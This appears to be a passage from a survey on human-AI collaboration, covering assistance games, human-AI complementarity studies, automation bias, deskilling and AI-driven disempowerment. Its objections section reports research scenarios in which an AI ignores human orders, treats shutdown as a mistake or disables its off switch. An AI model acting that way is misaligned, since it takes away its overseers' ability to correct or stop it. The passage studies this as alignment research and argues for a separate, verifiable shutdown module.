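| Assistant trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed other wrong ones itself.

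The gap between the two AI helpers is too large to be chance. But the imitating assistant had only nine sessions with a human helper to learn from in its final stage of training, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test the full method that developers use for chatbots, because it is hard to apply to this game. The participants' goal was also unusually clear, because the experimenters gave them a blueprint that specified every block. The argument for joint systems starts from goals that people can't fully state. The study is good evidence that a machine can infer a definite goal from someone's actions, but it doesn't test what happens when the person is still working out what she wants.

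Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions. A second model would play a user with a hidden task, and a third would judge whether the assistant completed it. The judge would still give a low score to an assistant that fooled the user, so this method would reward deception less than training on users' ratings does.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule from the ticket example to language models without further training. Given an ambiguous request, its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely each is. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and asks it only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. In one test, the system planned household cooking for users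 with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50 percent.

In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked users fewer questions when they could correct an answer afterwards, since a wrong answer was then easier to fix. A refundable ticket would have the same effect on the booking assistant. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions in this test, and more reasoning generally led them to ask even fewer. They seem to use the extra reasoning to refine an answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request. All the users in these tests were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it may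 miss a question that is useful only as a first step.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds and have to learn each other's signals. This is difficult because there are so many possible policies. With only ten goals and ten actions per player, there are already 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee: the players' average reward will eventually reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

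The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning method too, which real users won't do. Her goal can change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant's actions, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case of Bob, whose preferences the AI changes.

### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that a machine can model a person accurately enough. It can infer her goal from her actions only if it accounts correctly for how her goals lead to her actions. If a user always accepts the first train she is offered because she is busy, an assistant that models her as comparing every train will wrongly infer that she prefers early departures. Laidlaw and colleagues saw a version of this problem when the assistants they trained with near-perfectly rational simulated builders worked worst with other kinds of builder.

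Their own reply is to learn the model from data on real people. Milli and colleagues suggest another, in which the machine obeys at first while it tests how well its model predicts the person's orders, and keeps obeying if the predictions are bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that this check can fail. Suppose the machine can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the machine predicts her orders perfectly, but once it may act by itself it always performs the bad one. Better data and checks will catch many errors in the machine's model, but not errors in the terms the machine uses to describe what it observes.

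The game also assumes that a reward function can express the person's goal. If Chang is right, this assumption fails in hard choices, and the machine would mistake a commitment the person has just made for a preference she always had.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* analyzes the assistance game and argues that a machine should not describe a person by one precise utility function, but can use ordinary statistical learning to learn incomplete preferences. It also recommends utilities that put some considerations strictly ahead of others, so that no amount of convenience could outweigh safety, for example. These changes would keep the structure of the game but replace its simplest part, the single utility function. The rule for when to ask the person a question would become harder to apply, because the machine would no longer have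 a single number for the value of an answer.

The most serious objection is that the machine may wrongly conclude it has learned enough. Suppose the booking assistant puts the chance that its user wants the ticket at 99 percent when the evidence justifies only 50 percent. It expects to gain 9.7 by booking at once, but the true average for doing so is −5, and asking first would have been worth 4. Because the assistant is overconfident, it sees no reason to ask the question that would have exposed its mistake.

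Carey considers a case where a programmer has made a sign error. A risky action is worth +2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases the machine has the faulty reward function, in which the −50 appears as +54, and it takes the risky action whatever the human says. She therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, which lowers her average by 2.5, more than she could gain by any strategy. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, since it calculates that shutting down is a mistake. If the programmers instead force the machine to obey the switch, the human can get 0.9 on average, but only as long as the machine can't avoid situations where she could press it.

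This objection has divided two research groups in Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute between Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which favors assistance games, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doubts that they will work. In the article's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color but isn't sure which color that is. Because the AI is uncertain about the color but not about whether to make paperclips, it might ask people about colors while ignoring their objections to paperclips.

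Defenders can answer that a machine that has learned a person's goal has no need to defer, and that one with a well-chosen range of possible goals will keep learning until it learns the true one. Both points are correct if that range includes the true goal from the start. Carey argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is too much to compute. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine may not value learning at all, or may be unsure that what it learns from people will be their actual preferences.

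Even a machine with a correct range of goals might not wait for the human's decision. In *The Off-Switch Game*, that decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. He thinks this is feasible within the assistance game, provided the machine also has no incentive to remove the module. This division of work seems right, because the assistance game gives a machine good reasons to ask in ordinary cases, where its estimates are roughly right. The off switch is meant for cases where those estimates are badly wrong, so it shouldn't depend on them.

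### One human, one goal

All these objections concern how well the machine can learn θ. They don't cover whose goal θ is, which is an assumption of the model. If H is the doctor in the discharge case, the patient's interests count only as far as the doctor cares about them.

The model's inventors, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, knew about this limit and mention a group of people with competing objectives as an interesting extension. In the off-switch paper, they write that H could, at the extreme, stand for the whole human race. But this assumes that humanity has one reward function, and Gabriel and Ghazavi ask what to do when it doesn't.

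Their model has nevertheless shaped how others define the problem. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and think the habit of treating alignment as coordinating objective functions probably comes from the 2016 paper. Their own definition adds that alignment has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, separates misalignment that comes from badly specified objectives, from unequal information, and from conflicts among the people a system affects. The assistance game addresses the first two, since the machine starts without the right objective and learns it from someone who knows more. In his account, a system can do nearly perfectly on both and still be misaligned if it serves one group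 at the expense of another.

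## Whether people and AI together outperform AI alone

Mutual adaptation, handing hard choices back to people and the assistance game all rely on a person staying in the joint system. If that person makes the results worse than the AI's alone, anyone who competes on results has a reason to remove them, and the system then also loses its source of goals. A clinic whose software reads scans alone could then offer faster and more accurate diagnoses than one that pays radiologists to check them. Patients and insurers would move to that clinic without anyone having to decide that human judgment no longer matters. An approach to alignment that depends on people may therefore not survive unless people and AI together outperform AI alone.

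### The arithmetic of overruling a better machine

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist and an AI each judge whether 100 scans show a tumor. The AI judges 90 correctly. The radiologist judges 80 correctly, including 5 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong. They disagree on 20 scans, and she has to distinguish the 5 where she should overrule the AI from the 15 where she should not. Both are wrong on another 5 scans, but because they agree, she has no reason to look again.

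The pair's score is the AI's score, plus the errors she corrects, minus the correct answers she overturns. Suppose a new model gets 98 of 100 scans right, and she is right about one of its two errors. Her score is still 80, so she and the AI still disagree about 20 scans, but she would be right to overrule it on only one of them.

| What she does when they disagree | Average score if the AI gets 90 | Average score if the AI gets 98 |
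|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 90 | 98 |
| Always insists on her own answer | 80 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 85 | 89 |
| Overrules it in 80% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong | 91 | 95 |
| Overrules it only where she is right | 95 | 99 |

A radiologist who is fairly good at knowing when to trust the AI might overrule it in 80 percent of the cases where it is wrong and 20 percent of those where it is right. With the same skill, she would raise the old model's score by one point and lower the new model's by three.

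The reason is that her starting odds are worse with the new model. When she disagrees with the old model, the odds that she is right are 5 to 15, or 1 to 3. To justify overruling it, she needs a sign that is more than three times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. With the new model, the odds are 1 to 19, so the sign has to be more than 19 times as common. A sense that something looks odd might justify overruling the old model, but it will rarely justify overruling the new one.

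Her time also matters, because she has to read all 100 scans to find the 20 on which she and the model disagree. At six minutes each, that takes ten hours, for at most one more correct diagnosis with the new model. So a person can improve the results and still be dropped from the process because the improvement takes too much of her time.

The calculation assumes that there are two possible answers and that a person makes the final decision. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that with more than two options, a team can settle on an answer that neither member first proposed. It therefore treats the exchange of information between the partners as essential to complementarity. For example, a radiologist might mention an old injury that leads the AI to a third diagnosis, which could be correct even though both partners' first diagnoses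 were wrong.

### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

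On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combinations beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments illustrates this because the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73 percent were the same for each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and people with the AI 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

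In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. If their explanation is right, the stronger partner should make the final decision, and where that is the AI, the person should advise it. The AI might then still use what the person knows about a case, but the person could no longer reject its decision, which is a serious drawback for an approach that relies on people to correct the AI's goals.

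The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the kind of task. It was negative for tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). For open-ended creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference to joint performance.

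These experiments are now history. Most used classifiers and similar systems rather than generative AI, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that their results may not describe collaboration with current models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a successor limited to generative AI, with almost no overlap in the studies it covers:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
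|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results that include the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The losses have persisted with more capable AI. They may not have grown, because the two estimates' margins of error overlap, and the newer estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. But only 9 percent of the newer results include a measurement of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether people help the AI. The rest can only show whether AI helps people.

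*AutoAnalysis* also includes only peer-reviewed experiments. Since peer review takes time, many probably used models well behind those of late 2026. Better models should make it harder for people to add anything by overruling them, unless people and AI also work together better.

Dividing the work is the most promising change. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, measured against both people alone and the better partner alone. This result is tentative because the analysis tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments also differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

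In their own work, Vaccaro and colleagues chose the question and the rules for including a study, and AI agents did nearly everything else, including screening 15,495 records and extracting the numbers from 420 papers. A model from a different developer audited samples of the agents' work. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

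Studies from 2026 disagree about whether people still improve on what AI achieves alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model decided how much stock to order, with help from a standard ordering algorithm. When a person made the decision after seeing the model's advice, the average score was 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working separately. This 10 percent gain is far too large to be chance, but it is an average over only three scenarios.

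*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared people's and AI models' forecasts of how well new ventures would do. Combining the best human expert's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. Only a pair of two AI models did slightly better. However, the researchers combined forecasts made separately, so the study doesn't show what would happen if people and models discussed a venture before judging it.

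Averaging a person's forecasts with an AI's can improve on the AI alone even when the person is clearly less accurate, provided the two make different errors. If their errors are independent, a simple average beats the AI as long as the person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large as the AI's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3. Someone who has learned her judgment from the AI, or lost the skill to judge without it, will tend to repeat its errors.

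### Human contribution at AI companies

AI companies use their own models heavily, so their work may give an early indication of how long people remain useful. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The report found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated while people remained involved, but that research as a whole had not accelerated significantly.

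Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists build the next ones, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This is consistent with the 88 percent figure, since AI can speed up work that people still direct.

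OpenAI's estimates show how quickly the human share of the work can shrink. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its coding agents finished without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports that the agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

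These differences suggest a sensible division of labor for now, with agents watching the training runs and engineers writing or closely guiding the more difficult code. They also mean the division would need frequent revision.

Neither company's figures directly measure complementarity. The 88 percent figure shows how often people take part, not how much they improve the code. An engineer who steers an agent might prevent a serious error or explain the purpose of the change, which the agent had no way to know. She might also slow down work that the agent would have done equally well alone. To find out, the company would have to let agents finish a random sample of these changes alone and compare the results.

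### Human-engine teams in chess

Chess has already gone through a change of this kind. Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player can consult a chess program. Later "freestyle" tournaments let teams use any help they liked.

Early results mostly favored human-engine teams. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008 with games between engines in the same years, using Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine, to evaluate the moves. Human-engine teams made up half of the sample but had 42 of the 50 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice. However, the teams' average error was slightly larger than the engines'.

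By 2014, human-engine chess teams had a small advantage over engines playing alone. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reported on a tournament he directed, in which 30 participants could play as a human-engine team or let an engine play alone. After 18 of 29 rounds, teams had won 24 games against engines, lost 13 and drawn 59. If the two sides had been equally strong, a win-loss split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. Teams also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 percent with White, while engines scored 56 percent with White, so the first move explains only part of the lead.

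Teams won 4 games, lost 4 and drew 22 against Cryptic, a privately developed engine that ran on unusually powerful computers.

According to Nickel, people still contributed by steering the opening toward positions that suited them, deciding which lines deserved more of the computer's time, and comparing engines when their results differed. They also lost time operating the software and sometimes entered or interpreted moves wrongly. In one game, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen move, but several engines rated the position after it as roughly even. He trusted them and chose a line that led to a drawn endgame. In the three and a half minutes before he moved, his opponent saw one engine analyzing the queen move and recognized its strength. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win, and Houdini, another leading engine, took well over an hour. A person could still notice something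 important before some engines did, though Günes missed the win because he trusted his.

There is less evidence about when people stopped helping. In February 2016, a post signed "Tim" on a New York University website said people could still contribute in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) stated that engines had for years been too strong for the old kind of teamwork to make sense. Choosing between engines had become useful again because they now worked on different principles, but a program made the choice. People therefore probably stopped helping between 2014 and the early 2020s, and earlier in fast games than in slow ones, though no tournament record shows the exact year.

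In chess, the last human role was deciding which engine's advice to follow, and machines took over that role too. The same could happen to radiologists who check an AI's diagnoses, if a second AI can check them better. But chess is unusually favorable to machines because its rules define winning completely. A chess player contributes only skill, so once an engine has more of it, the player has nothing to add to the team.

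### Goals and accountability

Defenders of hybrid intelligence reply that outside chess, people also supply goals and accountability, which accuracy scores don't measure. Accuracy can only be scored against a known right answer. A biopsy can provide one for a scan, but no test can provide one for whether to discharge the woman with pneumonia who wanted to sleep in her own bed. Predicting readmission with 98 percent accuracy is not the same as making the right discharge decision in 98 percent of cases, because the decision also depends on how much risk she would accept for a night at home.

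Vaccaro and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that comparing people and AI together with people alone can be the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI's values differ from people's. Comparing them with the AI alone assumes that using the AI alone is acceptable. If the AI pursues the wrong goal, its higher score doesn't justify removing the person who might notice that the goal is wrong.

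Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose the AI with 98 correct diagnoses makes one ordinary error that does 1 unit of harm and one dangerous error that does 50. The radiologist catches the dangerous error but wrongly overrules three correct diagnoses, each of which also does 1 unit of harm. Accuracy falls from 98 to 96 percent, but total harm falls from 51 units to 4. If she is especially likely to catch dangerous errors, that is a good reason to keep her. Experiments are needed to show whether people are better at this than current models, and the models may turn out to be better.

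People can set goals without taking part in every case, so the reply about goals is only partly convincing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They can do this while agents carry out most of the work. Similarly, a hospital board could choose how many false alarms to accept and leave reading the scans to software.

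Competition may therefore remove people from individual decisions first and leave them in charge of general goals. People would keep some control, but they would lose the case-by-case control that the argument for joint systems depends on.

The need for someone to be accountable is another reason to involve people, though not necessarily in every decision. A hospital director can answer for software that she tested and approved, just as she answers for other equipment. If a rule instead requires a radiologist to sign every diagnosis, and her changes lower accuracy from 98% to 95%, three more diagnoses in every hundred will be wrong. The radiologist would also take the blame for errors she had little chance of preventing.

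The reply also doesn't refute the argument from competition. A hospital that drops the conversation about the patient's home saves the doctor's time immediately, but the statistics that insurers compare don't measure the value of a night in her own bed. Goals and accountability may be good reasons to keep people involved, but competitors will act on them only if laws, insurers or patients make them.

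### A test that could settle the dispute

No single experiment could show that people add something in general, because complementarity depends on the task, the cases and the way the partners work together. An experiment could settle it for a particular use, such as reading scans with a current model. Researchers would need experienced radiologists with a normal amount of time, new scans with known outcomes, and four groups:

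- Radiologists working alone
- The AI working alone
- Radiologists working with the AI
- The AI working with a second AI from another developer, which checks its answers

Most experiments don't include a group with two AIs, but the venture forecasts and the history of chess both suggest that this may be the alternative human-AI teams really have to beat. If a second AI catches the same errors as a radiologist, the hospital can't justify paying for her time on grounds of accuracy. Researchers should also weight errors by the harm they do and report the result separately from human engagement, which the proposed team utility measure does not do.

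The experiment needs more scans as AI becomes more accurate. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 percent takes about 430 scans in each group, with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 98 to 99 percent takes about 2,300 in each group. Using the same scans for both groups could reduce these numbers.

One round would not be enough, because a lead over this year's model may disappear with the next. If radiologists with AI outperformed both AI-only groups over several generations of models, the argument from competition would be much weaker in that field. If their lead disappeared, as it did in chess, the case for keeping radiologists would depend on goals and accountability.

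That case needs a different test. Researchers could have a joint system and an AI alone decide on similar discharges, then ask patients and families some weeks later whether they endorse the decisions, without revealing which system made them. If they clearly preferred the joint system's decisions even where the AI predicted readmissions more accurately, the doctor would be contributing something that the accuracy score doesn't measure. If they saw no difference, those who defend the doctor's role would have to explain what she contributed.

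## Whether the person keeps real influence over the joint system

A hospital can have a doctor approve every discharge even if her opinion never changes a decision. Such a doctor can't correct the system's goals or reasonably answer for its decisions. Correcting goals and being accountable are the main reasons to keep people involved once AI is more accurate, and both require the doctor to influence what the joint system does.

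### A test of influence

One test is whether the outcome would have been different if the person had judged differently. If software discharges patients by itself and notifies the doctor afterwards, the answer is no. But a doctor who clicks to accept or reject each recommendation passes, even if she accepts whatever the software recommends, because the patient would have stayed if she had clicked "reject".

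The test therefore needs a second question, which is what her judgment depends on. An experimenter could vary the machine's advice and, separately, a fact that only the doctor can find out, such as whether someone will be at home. With invented numbers, the share of patients who are discharged might look like this:

| | Someone at home | Nobody at home |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends discharge | 90% | 85% |
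| Assistant recommends another night | 15% | 10% |

Reversing the assistant's advice changes the discharge rate by 75 points, compared with 5 points for the fact that only the doctor could supply. She takes part in every decision but has little influence. Giving her more influence could improve the results or make them worse.

Most studies measure something narrower than real influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a method that counts cases in which a person first judges correctly, then switches to the machine's wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, also counts the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. Both measures require people to give their own answer before they see the machine's.

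### Accepting the machine's answer

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias causes two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, and an error of omission when she misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. For example, a doctor makes an error of omission when she fails to ask about a patient's home because the discharge assistant never mentions it.

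A randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested how wrong AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

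| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The physicians did not simply copy the AI. If they had adopted every wrong diagnosis it gave and matched the first group on the other three cases, they would have ranked the correct diagnosis first only about 45 percent of the time. Their actual loss of 14 points was about a third of what complete copying would have caused. Still, bad advice made their diagnoses noticeably less accurate, even though they were trained and could have ignored the AI.

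The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation that separates the two effects, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. People therefore tend to lose influence over the joint system when they most need help.

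Current models make far fewer errors than the researchers planted. Rarer errors do less harm in total, but a doctor who sees one wrong recommendation in 50 has less reason to look for errors.

Automation bias doesn't occur in every setting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is evidence that the physicians did not adopt the chatbot's text wholesale, though the notes could also look alike because the chatbot suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

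### Judgments that drift toward the machine's

A machine can also change how a person judges later cases. In one of a series of experiments by the psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and they leaned slightly toward "sad". An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, and new participants who interacted with the algorithm became more biased. The effect was stronger than when people interacted with other people, and participants often didn't realize how much the algorithm had influenced them.

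*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. The participants had anchored on the score, meaning they started from it and stayed too close to it. Such influence may not last. The same work reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back.

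Drift is hard to detect by counting how often people abandon a correct first answer. If a doctor has already picked up the assistant's habits, her first answer will match the assistant's even when it is wrong, so she has no correct answer to abandon. An evaluator would again need to compare her decisions with her earlier ones, or with those of doctors who have never used the assistant.

### Loss of skill

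Deskilling makes people less able to notice a machine's errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience.

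In late 2021, the centers introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the date of each examination then determined whether it was switched on. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

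The later group of patients was slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but it included more men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, saw several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly less serious growths.

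A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

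| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. This group's sample is large enough to make a lasting drop of six points unlikely.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference between the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully while AI was part of their routine. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software, since it hadn't improved their results. The Norwegian measure also excludes small polyps,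 which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

Losing a skill doesn't always reduce a person's influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the facts correctly, to judge what matters to them or to act on their values. A doctor who can't calculate a readmission risk by hand can still ask a patient what she wants, but a radiologist who can no longer read scans can't notice when the software is wrong.

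### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that included two Anthropic researchers, looked for loss of influence in ordinary AI use. For the main part of their study, they analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own or her actions less consistent with her values.

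Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking the AI to judge whether you are a good person counts as moderate, and trusting only the AI's ethical guidance counts as severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations on personal matters, occurring in about 8 percent of those on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those on health care and wellness, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

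Some conversations showed signs that the potential had become real. Users appeared to have acted on false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by the AI and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because the method can find such cases only if the user returns to the same conversation and reports what happened.

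The ratings are less certain than the sample size suggests. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that a human had not rated severe.

The users mostly asked to be told what to say or who was right, and they seldom objected to the answer. They also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors and other experts. But a person who sends a message written by AI is in full control by the simple test of influence, because she could have decided not to send it. The regret suggests that she had never formed her own judgment about what to say.

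Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI that works alone. If these teams win because they are faster, and their human members stop acting on their own values, work could move away from what people want even though every team still includes a person.

### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

People also influence AI before anyone uses it, by selecting training data, rating outputs and auditing models. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that alignment depends on human judgment at every one of these stages and that researchers have paid too little attention to how good that judgment is. The paper, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, names five bottlenecks. Each could affect the supervision of a discharge assistant:

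| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgment | A doctor rates a recommendation more highly when it appears next to a worse one |
| Plural and contested values | Doctor, patient and family disagree about how much risk is acceptable |
| Limited attention and throughput | One doctor can't check hundreds of recommendations a day carefully |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | After a relapse at home, the doctor can't easily work out what would have happened in hospital |
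| Expertise-limited verification | The doctor can't tell whether a risk estimate of 8 percent is right |

Voudouris and colleagues want to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable when AI produces more than people can monitor and does work beyond their unaided expertise. They propose a research program on the five bottlenecks, drawing on the cognitive and social sciences. A related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, asks what people's ratings of AI outputs measure. Psychologists have known for decades that adding an irrelevant option can change which of the others people prefer, but AI researchers have rarely applied this to ratings of open-ended text.

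Collecting more ratings helps only with errors that raters don't share. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 70 percent of the time. If the raters' mistakes are independent, a majority of 25 raters will be right about 98 percent of the time. If everyone gets the same 30 percent of questions wrong, the majority will be right 70 percent of the time, however many raters there are. The UK AI Security Institute has therefore asked researchers to find ways to reduce systematic error when a model knows more than the people who rate it.

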